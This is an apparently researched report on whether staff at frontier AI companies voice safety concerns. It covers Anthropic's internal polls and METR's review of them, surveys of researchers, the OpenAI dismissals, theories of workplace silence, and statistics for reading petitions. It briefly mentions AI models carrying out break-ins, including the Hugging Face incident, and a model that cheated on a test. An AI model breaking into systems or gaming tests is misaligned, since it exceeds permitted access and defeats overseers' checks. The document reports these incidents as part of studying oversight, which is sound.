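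The participants had several explanations for the gap between companies and universities. One was that company researchers had watched the models improve from close up. Some pointed out that committed believers leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies need to impress investors. If the gap exists because believers move to the companies, company staff were already more worried about powerful AI when they were hired, and their opinions are weaker evidence of what they have learned inside.

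### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

Anthropic asks employees about its new models and publishes some of the answers in system cards, the documents in which companies report a model's abilities and risks. It has done this since at least May 2025, when it included an "internal model use survey" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.

The company has also published a broader survey of how its staff use Claude. The results of that survey and of three polls from 2026 follow.

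| Survey | People | Subject | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers and researchers, 2025 | 132 | How they use Claude at work | They used it for 60% of their work and reported a 50% gain in productivity |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it? | Nobody thought so, after Anthropic had gone back to five of them |
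| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 18 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, now or after three months of such improvements? | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | About 130 | How much more productive it made them than having no AI | About four times, on average |

Anthropic recruited the 132 respondents through internal channels and by approaching people on different teams. A response rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many people saw the invitation. *Anthropic Says Its Employees Use Claude for 60% of Work* (2026) reports the headline results but treats another figure as more interesting: 27 per cent of the work done with AI would not have been done without it.

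The poll on Opus 4.6 mattered most because Anthropic used it as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the poll in unusual detail because Anthropic gave the reviewers the questions and a summary of what happened afterwards.

Employees could see from the survey's first line that it was a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. The key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The most sceptical answer available was that the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent, so the results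 do not show which estimate was more typical.

Five of the 16 employees gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them by direct message. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought a fair summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

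Anthropic asked some respondents whether they had understood the question, which is reasonable, but it asked only those whose answers suggested that the model was more dangerous. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they had imagined too high a threshold was not asked to reconsider, so the corrections could only make the model look less dangerous. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents it questioned, though METR had read only summaries of the exchanges. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests.

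Anthropic did not hold a follow-up for Mythos Preview, though it wrote in the system card that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before. Initially, five of 16 people gave something other than the most sceptical answer about Opus 4.6, and at least five of 18 thought that Mythos Preview was already good enough or had an even chance of getting there. The published results show a jump from none to five, but much of it could come from the missing follow-up. Samples this small also could not show a modest change in opinion.

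Anthropic could message the five to follow up because it knew who they were. That may make this method less useful for learning about dissent. An engineer who doesn't mind her employer knowing what she thinks of a model's coding might well mind it knowing whether she thinks the company released that model too early.

### What does "four times more productive" mean?

The fourth poll had a larger sample, but its wording was more of a problem. According to METR (2026), it was a 130-person poll on Slack, Anthropic's workplace messaging app. Anthropic reported the average but did not include the question in the system card.

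*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two things an employee might mean by saying that AI makes her four times more productive. She might mean that last week's tasks would have taken her four times as long without AI. Or she might mean that AI is as valuable to the company as having her work at four times her normal speed on everything from coding to meetings. The second claim is much stronger, because people with AI do many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The post's guess is that the figure in the second sense is closer to 1.5, and that Anthropic employees who have considered the matter carefully would mostly agree.

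METR's own survey supports the worry about wording. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster, but median estimates of the increase in the value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the lower estimates may be too high, because people in an earlier METR experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

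METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. It paid about 70 per cent of participants an average of $200, but only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. METR would like somebody to repeat the study inside the major AI companies. Redwood Research also wants outsiders to survey or interview the companies' staff, but would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about productivity than from an unbiased sample. That makes sense for a factual question that some people know more about than others, but a survey of how common dissent is would also need to include employees who are indifferent or uninformed.

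The answers from early 2026 are already dated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, by the company's own measure. Employees who thought in February that no model could soon replace a junior colleague may have since changed their minds.

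*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed company safety policies and found that only xAI's mentioned employee surveys. xAI proposed asking staff what they expected from future AI, such as new capabilities and benchmark results. An employee could give these forecasts without revealing whether she thought xAI was being careful enough.

### Surveys of AI researchers at large

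Much larger surveys cover people who publish AI research, wherever they work. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors, chosen at random from a list it had built from an online archive of papers, and offered no payment for taking part. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited. It gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey.

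The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as human extinction. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. In a separate question, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The 3.4 per cent given in the study's abstract covers only worries classed as existential risk. The team put worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified dangers in four separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives a larger but still small minority of at most 12 per cent. The true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

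In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, AI Impacts instead asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as if they could predict the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves out other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

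Their own question has the opposite weakness. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, the typical answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, may still worry most about misinformation because she sees it every day. She would count as worried in one survey and not in the other without contradicting herself. A journalist could accurately report whichever number suits the story. Comparing the two groups of researchers properly would require asking the same people both questions.

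Other surveys ask about neither disclosure nor dissent. O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In another, about 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

We can learn little from these surveys about the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. AI Impacts recruited people through their contributions to major conferences and journals, and UCL recruited people who had written papers, so an engineer who never publishes had almost no chance of being invited to either survey. AI Impacts' headline figures also combine company researchers with academics. UCL compared sectors, but only 23 per cent of its respondents (about 980 people) worked in industry or government, and "industry" includes any firm that employs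 someone who has written a paper on AI.

UCL found mostly small differences between sectors. Researchers in firms were more likely than academics to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. They were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. Forty-three per cent of researchers in industry and 47 per cent in academia said that companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, but the difference was not statistically significant.

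Researchers at the leading AI companies may differ more from academics than these figures suggest. In the UCL survey, 5 per cent of people who thought human-level AI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think so. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that staff at those companies take human-level AI more seriously than academics do. If so, a sample made up mostly of academics would understate how worried company staff are. This is a guess based on two studies that sampled people differently, and a lot has happened since the summer of 2024.

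### What no survey has measured

No known published survey shows what share of any AI company's staff think their employer takes too many risks, or what share think it is too cautious. Both figures would be equally useful for judging how representative the dissenters are. Nor does any known published survey show what staff think of Google's contract with the Pentagon or a pause in training. The companies may have asked such questions in private staff surveys, but they have not published the answers.

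Nobody has published a figure for how many AI company employees had a serious concern last year and told no one, or how many reported one and suffered for it.

A company could draw a random sample because it has a list of everyone who works there. But its staff would have to believe that it could not trace their answers, which may be hard at OpenAI after the reports about its search for leakers. Staff might trust an outside researcher more, but the researcher would have to find them through a source like LinkedIn, where job titles are often vague or out of date.

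Asking employees what they think their colleagues believe would also be useful. If 60 per cent of a company's researchers wanted to slow down but most guessed that only 20 per cent did, that would be pluralistic ignorance, and publishing the result might change what people were willing to say. Repeating the questions every few months would show whether events change opinions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered the same questions in June 2026 and again in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Without the June answers, nobody can tell whether those events made people more worried or only more willing to say so.

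## Why employees stay silent, and what makes them speak

Researchers have studied silence at work for decades, mostly in other industries, and the reasons they found for it also appear in accounts from AI companies.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time business students with full-time jobs in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important problem with their bosses. Most often the problem was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, though a fifth of the 40 mentioned ethics or fairness. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 per cent feared damaging relationships they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5 per cent feared punishment, such as losing a job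 or a promotion. The sample is too small to rank these reasons reliably (12 people feared a label and nine feared punishment), but fear of punishment clearly explains only part of the silence.

### Money, contracts and dismissal

Employees who lose their jobs at an AI company give up their unvested shares, and OpenAI's old exit agreements put vested shares at risk too. The more the company is worth, the more they lose by leaving. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning in September 2026 to list their shares within a year, so employees with doubts at that time had a good reason to wait until they could sell.

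The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits in the United States from 1996 to 2004. They kept 216 that involved large companies and apparently serious allegations, and read about 800 news items on each to find out who had first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees had done so in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the SEC. Of these employees, 45 per cent did not give their names. Among those who did, 82 per cent alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

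That 82 per cent describes at most about 20 people and rests on their own allegations. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarises a much larger survey from 2011, in which 65 per cent of American workers who had seen wrongdoing reported it, and only 22 per cent of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. The survey counted reports of every kind, most of which never reached a newspaper, while Dyck and colleagues counted only people who set off a public scandal. An AI engineer who tells her manager that a test was sloppy is closer to the workers in the survey than to the people Dyck and colleagues studied, unless she takes the results to a journalist.

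Among those who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as the reason. For every 100 witnesses, about 14 reported what they saw and said they were punished, and about 16 kept quiet because they were afraid.

Dyck and colleagues also found that for many employees in the fraud cases, the main benefit of coming forward was avoiding legal liability for the fraud. AI staff mostly lack this motive, because a researcher who objects to a lawful but risky practice has no such liability to avoid.

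### What colleagues learned from three dismissals

On 11 September 2026, the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so (quoted in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed him, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on the disputed charge of mishandling sensitive information.

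Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that while OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about its Astra model, its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their messages on the encrypted app Signal. According to Huo, Korbak said the company put nothing in writing and told him only that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the technical contact for that investigation. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email, and that she had tried to have that access removed.

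Wang said the lesson for her former colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They repeated the company's denial, described its internal debates as "often spirited and highly critical", and said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described.

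A colleague can become more careful without deciding who is right. Suppose she put the chance of losing her job over a critical post at 1 per cent in September and 5 per cent in October. If dismissal would cost her $500,000 in shares, the expected cost of the post has risen from $5,000 to $25,000, even though she still thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth.

Uncertainty about the rules adds to the effect. In their open letter, the three wrote that staff had been free to disagree openly and encouraged to draw on outside safety experts, and that employees were "now unclear on where they stand". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes both passages. Employees who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably avoid some conversations that the company would have permitted.

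### A small field, and visas

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their researchers know one another from earlier jobs, conferences and shared houses. Someone known for leaking may find that every suitable employer has heard about it. But dissent has not always ended careers. Two former OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 later joined Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who signed while working at Google DeepMind, still leads a team there. All three argued openly rather than leaking, and Anthropic recruits people who worry about safety. An engineer who specialises in making models faster would be less sure that her next employer would value her outspokenness.

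Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Speaking up is therefore riskier for her than for an American colleague. AI dissenters have said little about visas in their public accounts, but those accounts leave out anyone who stayed silent because of a visa.

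### Losing influence while keeping the job

Many employees expect consequences milder than dismissal. One insider told AIWI that using the official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), which quotes the insider, also describes how organisations outside AI commonly move the person who complained to another team and leave the person responsible in place.

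Milliken and colleagues explain why being seen as a troublemaker can hurt an employee so much. Her coworkers start to hear even her ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. They stop inviting her to discussions and become slower to help, so she does her job less well, which seems to confirm that she was never good at it. No manager has to order any of this, so she has nothing to report as retaliation.

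OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Earlier, after a major security incident, he had sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from espionage. By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for sending it, and the company questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him. This is one side of a dispute, but a colleague who believed it would conclude that even writing to the board was risky.

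Influence matters most to the people with the strongest worries. A safety researcher may have joined a company so that she could have a say when it makes a dangerous decision. If she objects to a rushed release in March, managers may not consult her about a worse one in June. Demis Hassabis has argued that people who earn trust inside Google can affect such decisions, and he may be right. But an employee can always find a reason to save her influence for a more important dispute, and she can keep doing so until she leaves.

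### Seeming alarmist

Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI said in September 2026 that AI staff had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. The next month, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), a press report, described a study in which AI workers held back safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. However, "AI workers" can include people with little connection to the companies that build the leading models.

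Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind this kind of caution. They began with interviews at a large corporation and used surveys to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the paper, lists five:

- the boss feels attached to the way things are, and will take criticism of it personally;
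- nobody should speak without solid data or a solution;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up damages a career.

These beliefs helped explain who stayed silent even after the researchers allowed for other causes. People take the rules for granted, often without having tested them on their current boss.

The demand for data is hard to meet for someone worried about AI. A researcher can show that today's model cheated on a test, but she cannot produce data on a model that nobody has trained yet. A warning about next year therefore fails to meet the demand, however carefully reasoned it is. Jacob Coxon's critics applied the same standard when they asked him for screenshots.

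Detert and Edmondson also found that employees' reluctance to speak up often doesn't feel like fear. In a passage quoted by Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they write that speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Asking AI staff whether they fear retaliation would miss these employees, because they could truthfully answer no.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A researcher who expects months of objections to such a paper may choose another subject without anyone having censored the work.

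### The belief that nothing will change

Several insiders told AIWI that they expected official reports to achieve nothing. One didn't know the company's procedures well and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", since asking for the whistleblowing policy suggests that one has something to report. AIWI says that reports sometimes go to human-resources staff who don't know what to do with them. People who talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, and AIWI had a reasonably good impression of at least one company. OpenAI answered its critics in 2024 by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

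The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan tested a related idea, that people keep quiet because they feel powerless. They ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that feeling powerless played a key part in employees' silence. At an AI company, famous researchers do not necessarily feel less powerless than their colleagues. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including some vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work, but it signed an agreement within hours.

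Employees may take a concern outside the company when raising it internally seems futile. According to AIWI, three-quarters of people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem internally. Jan Leike, who resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety work in May 2024, said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

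### Loyalty, and waiting for someone else

Writers on business ethics have long weighed an employee's duty to protect her employer against her duty to the public. EBSCO summarises the older view that loyalty obliges staff to keep damaging information inside the company. But affection for particular people is often a stronger tie than loyalty to the employer. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, a fifth of employees kept quiet partly to avoid hurting somebody, including a man who didn't want to make his retiring predecessor look bad. An AI researcher may hesitate to report a flawed safety test for the same reason if a friend ran it.

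At AI companies, loyalty to a mission is another reason to stay silent. An employee who believes her company is the most careful of the leading developers may worry that embarrassing it would help a less careful rival, and the more she fears AI, the more this matters. But the same loyalty can also make people argue harder, as Hirschman thought. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said they were "immensely proud" to have belonged to the company. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* had the impression that they had pushed the company to do better and also defended it from criticism they considered unfair.

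People are also more likely to stay silent when they know there are many other witnesses. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, during which one speaker appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. Similarly, if 300 people at an AI company can open the log of a worrying test, each may reasonably assume that somebody better placed has already raised the concern.

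Milliken and colleagues found a similar pattern at work. Of the 34 people who had kept silent, 26 said that their colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. Unlike the students on the intercom, these employees could ask one another what to do, and some did, but all 26 still kept silent.

### How a group misjudges itself

When enough people hide their opinions, the others can't find out what the group thinks. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people weigh their private opinions against the disapproval they would face for expressing them. Everyone who pretends to agree makes disagreement look rarer, so the next person expects more disapproval for speaking up. A policy that most people dislike can survive this way for years and then collapse within weeks once a few people stop pretending. Kuran's main example was the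 fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised even their opponents.

People can misjudge what a group thinks even when nobody lies. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed this in 1993 by asking Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average, but guessed that the average student's was about 7. Both figures were for the same group, so they could not both be right. Students could see each other drinking at parties but not each other's misgivings. Over a term, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they imagined, though the women's did not.

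Employees at an AI lab could make a similar mistake. They see their colleagues come in every day and make the model more capable, but they can't see which of them worry about it. A worried engineer may take her colleagues' diligence as a sign that they aren't worried, and they may read hers the same way.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what their peers think can change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott gathered about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of roughly 30 from the same neighbourhoods, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men could sign their wives up for a job-matching service,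 and 32 per cent of the informed men did so, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Some months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 per cent of the other wives.

The only new information the men received was about their neighbours, not about work or women. Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that a false belief about other people was holding them back. It is weaker evidence of how AI staff would react, because signing up for a job service is private and no employer is watching, while a researcher who learns that most of her colleagues share her worry still has to post it under her own name.

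### One changed threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose that 100 employees all want a pause in training, and that each will say so in public once a certain number of colleagues, their threshold, have done so. The first has a threshold of 0 and will speak whatever the others do. The second has a threshold of 1, the third of 2, and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

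If the second employee has a mortgage and so waits for two colleagues to speak instead of one, the first employee still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because none of them will speak after only one colleague has. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51 and nobody's opinion has changed, but a journalist would report a staff revolt at the first company and a lone malcontent at the second.

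If the gap is further along, more people speak before the process stops. For example, if the threshold of the employee at 50 rises to 51, exactly 50 people speak. And if an alarming event, such as a dismissal, raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody speaks, because nobody is willing to go first.

Real thresholds depend on who has spoken as well as how many. An employee may need to hear from only one person if that person runs her team, and may ignore fifty strangers. Some people will never speak because they don't agree with the dissent. The model is most useful as a warning against judging employees' opinions by the number who speak.

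### Was September 2026 a cascade?

The statements of September 2026 may have been a cascade, in which Coxon's post on 8 September made it easier for the next person to speak, who made it easier for another. Or they may have been a shared reaction to the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, which alarmed many people at once. In that case, those people would have spoken without Coxon.

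Some of the evidence for a shared reaction predates Coxon's post. Staff of three companies met to discuss the break-in, more than 1,000 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Jakub Pachocki published his warning a day or two before Coxon resigned. Huo reports that the break-in contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. Roy Bahat, an investor, told The Irish Times that "sober researchers" who had prided themselves on being even-handed were now "sounding terrified", which suggests that their opinions had changed as well as their tone.

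The timing and wording of the bluntest statements fit a cascade better. Seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's post, and then three of his colleagues at Anthropic backed him within about two days. Wang posted about the danger in response to Coxon's resignation. On 10 September Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, using nearly the same words and number as Evan Hubinger had at Anthropic. The Anthropic employee who wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying" was describing an opinion that colleagues already shared with each other and that outsiders could now hear.

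Both probably happened. The July incidents worried more people, or made them more worried, which lowered many people's thresholds for speaking, and Coxon's post then set off the public statements. Even this is uncertain, because Anthropic published its assessment of four break-ins by its own models on 9 September. Anyone who spoke on the 10th could have been reacting to that news as well as to Coxon's example.

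If it was a cascade, it was a short one, since press reports named only about a dozen people at companies with many thousands of staff. Perhaps the next person needed to see fifty colleagues speak first, or perhaps the rest disagreed. Private messages from August would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether people who stayed silent in September had been voicing the same fears to friends. It would also help to ask those who posted whether they would have done so if Coxon had stayed in his job.

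### When alarm is the norm

These reasons for silence also apply to employees who are not worried. On a team whose members joined to prevent a catastrophe, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may fear being called naive, complacent or in it for the money. She depends on those colleagues for help and references. Saying "I think this will be fine" also breaks the rule that people need solid data before speaking up, because she can't prove that a future model will be safe.

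Rank may add to the pressure. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more concerned. If so, a junior sceptic there who says what she thinks is contradicting her superiors. In November 2023, all but 23 of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to the board, which showed employees there how conspicuous a small minority can become. The Princeton study suggests that some sceptics may also gradually adopt the alarm they believe everyone else feels, and so no longer have doubts to hide.

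On a safety team of 20, 12 people might expect a disaster and eight might doubt it. If the eight keep quiet, any of the 12 could sincerely tell a reporter that everybody on the team is frightened. On a product team at the same company, the proportions may be reversed, with the worried people keeping quiet. If the true figures were published, the safety team would find fewer worried colleagues than it expected, and the product team would find more.

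There is little direct evidence that sceptics of AI risk are being silenced. No prominent employee has resigned in protest at too much caution, and contented people have less reason to speak. Sceptics also face less pressure than worried employees do. A worried employee risks annoying the people who control her pay, while a sceptic mainly risks her friends' regard, because her opinion suits a company that wants to release its next product. But interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that fear of losing friends' regard is enough to keep people quiet, and reporters have looked harder for frightened AI employees than anyone has for sceptical ones.

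### What lowers the barriers

Money has the clearest measured effect. Under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government, a whistleblower can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of healthcare frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries, and the difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average, which would be more than most AI researchers' shares are worth. No comparable reward exists for reporting a dangerous model, and the AI whistleblower bill in Congress would not create one.

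One study found no evidence that the legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made employees more likely to come forward. Its data ended two years after Congress passed the act, so the effect may have needed longer to appear. The result still fits Korbak's account of his dismissal, since an employee who is told the reasons only orally has little evidence to prove retaliation.

Managers can help employees who feel powerless to speak up. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that in studies by Morrison, See and Pan, feeling powerless mattered significantly less when employees saw their supervisor as open to suggestions. But announcing openness may not be enough. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have declared its support for open dialogue whether it meant it or not, so staff learn little from the declaration. They would learn more if the company did something that a company hostile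 to criticism wouldn't, such as promoting a well-known critic. The three researchers asked for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be an easier step.

To counter the belief that speaking up changes nothing, AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what came of them, how many reporters complained of retaliation, and how far staff trust the system. No AI company had agreed to publish outcomes by early 2026, so nobody knows whether doing so would encourage employees to speak. Bad figures might well confirm their fears. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that staff have more power than they think, because companies depend on scarce talent and fear that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys". However, the recent success he describes involved pressure from outside the company. Anthropic promised to rewrite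 part of a draft federal AI bill after critics attacked it online.

Of the barriers to speaking up, the Saudi experiment is most relevant to the fear of seeming alarmist and the opposite fear of seeming complacent. Publishing the results of an anonymous staff poll alongside the staff's guesses at those results would help whichever group had underestimated its size.

A company could counter the assumption that someone else will speak by making one named person responsible for recording objections before each release. The intercom experiment suggests that people act when they know it is up to them, though it involved students and a medical emergency. Loyalty is harder to change, and perhaps nobody should want to remove it. A company can at least let people report a faulty test without naming the colleague who ran it.

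When employees speak out together, nobody has to go first. *Pacing the Frontier* already had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, so no signer had to stand alone in public. An organiser can offer more safety by promising to keep every name secret until, say, 200 people have signed. In Granovetter's second company, where one person's mortgage kept 99 people quiet, all of them would have signed if the organiser had promised to publish only at 100 signatures.

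## What a few self-selected voices can show about the rest

Employees have many reasons to keep quiet, so the number who speak is a poor guide to how many agree with them. An outsider can use simple arithmetic to see how much she can infer from a petition, a handful of anonymous sources or a survey that anyone may answer, and what else she would need to know.

### From signatures to agreement

Andrew Trask estimated that about 1,095 of some 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or 4.2 per cent, had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its launch. If every signer agreed with the letter, the true level of agreement could be anywhere from 4.2 per cent, if all the non-signers disagreed, to 100 per cent, if they all agreed but did not sign.

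The economist Charles Manski developed methods for working with ranges like this. He first finds the range the data allow with no assumptions about the missing people, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it.

Here the missing fact is what share of the people who agreed also signed. If that share is s, then:

agreement = 4.2% ÷ s

| Share of those who agree who sign (s) | Share of all staff who agree |
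| --- | --- |
| 4.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 100% | 4.2% |

The same 1,095 signatures can support different estimates of how many people agreed, depending on the value chosen for s. Someone who thinks signing was easy and safe will choose a high value and conclude that few people agreed, while someone who thinks staff were frightened or busy will choose a low value and conclude that many did. A later rise in the count wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it could come from more agreement or from more willingness to sign.

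Asking people who didn't sign would help much more. Suppose a researcher picked 50 of them at random, all 50 answered honestly, and 15 said they agreed with the letter. That is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Including the signers, about 33 per cent of all staff would agree, and the true figure would probably be between 21 and 45 per cent. That range is 24 points wide, compared with 96 points from the 1,095 signatures alone.

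For the OpenAI letter of November 2023, which 747 of 770 employees signed, the same method gives a range of only 97 to 100 per cent because so few employees were silent. But the method assumes every signer agreed, which is much less certain for a letter that people felt pressure to sign.

### Twenty-four random people and twenty-four volunteers

Suppose the sources for Axios's November 2026 article about unreleased models were 24 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which together have about 16,000 staff, and that all 24 thought the models were unsafe to release.

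If the reporter had drawn the 24 names at random from a staff list, their unanimous view that the models were unsafe would be strong evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. If only half the staff held that view, all 24 people would share it in about one in 17 million random samples. Even if 88 per cent held it, all 24 would share it only about 5 per cent of the time. A statistician could then say with 95 per cent confidence that more than 88 per cent of staff thought the models unsafe.

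But the 24 were all willing to talk to a reporter. If half of the 16,000 thought the models unsafe and 0.3 per cent of those 8,000 people talked, the reporter would have 24 sources. If only 5 per cent thought so and 3 per cent of those 800 people talked, she would also have 24. The article would look the same in both cases, although the first company would have ten times as many worried employees.

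It would help to know how many people the reporter approached and what the others told her, but news stories hardly ever include these details. If she had contacted 40 employees, of whom 24 were worried, 12 weren't and four didn't reply, readers would learn much more than if she had contacted 2,000 and heard back only from the 24.

### How far off is an opt-in survey?

A survey that any employee may answer has one advantage over a petition, which is that people who disagree can take part too. It will still mislead if people with one opinion are likelier to answer than people with the other. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how much:

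error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the survey's average minus the true average for all staff. ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and holding the opinion, f is the share of staff who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest, at 0.5, when staff are evenly split.

Suppose that 1,095 of 26,259 employees answer a survey, half of all staff are worried, and ρ is 0.05. The response rate is 4.17 per cent, so the middle term is about 4.8 and the error is 0.05 × 4.8 × 0.5, or 12 percentage points. In the survey, 62 per cent of respondents would be worried.

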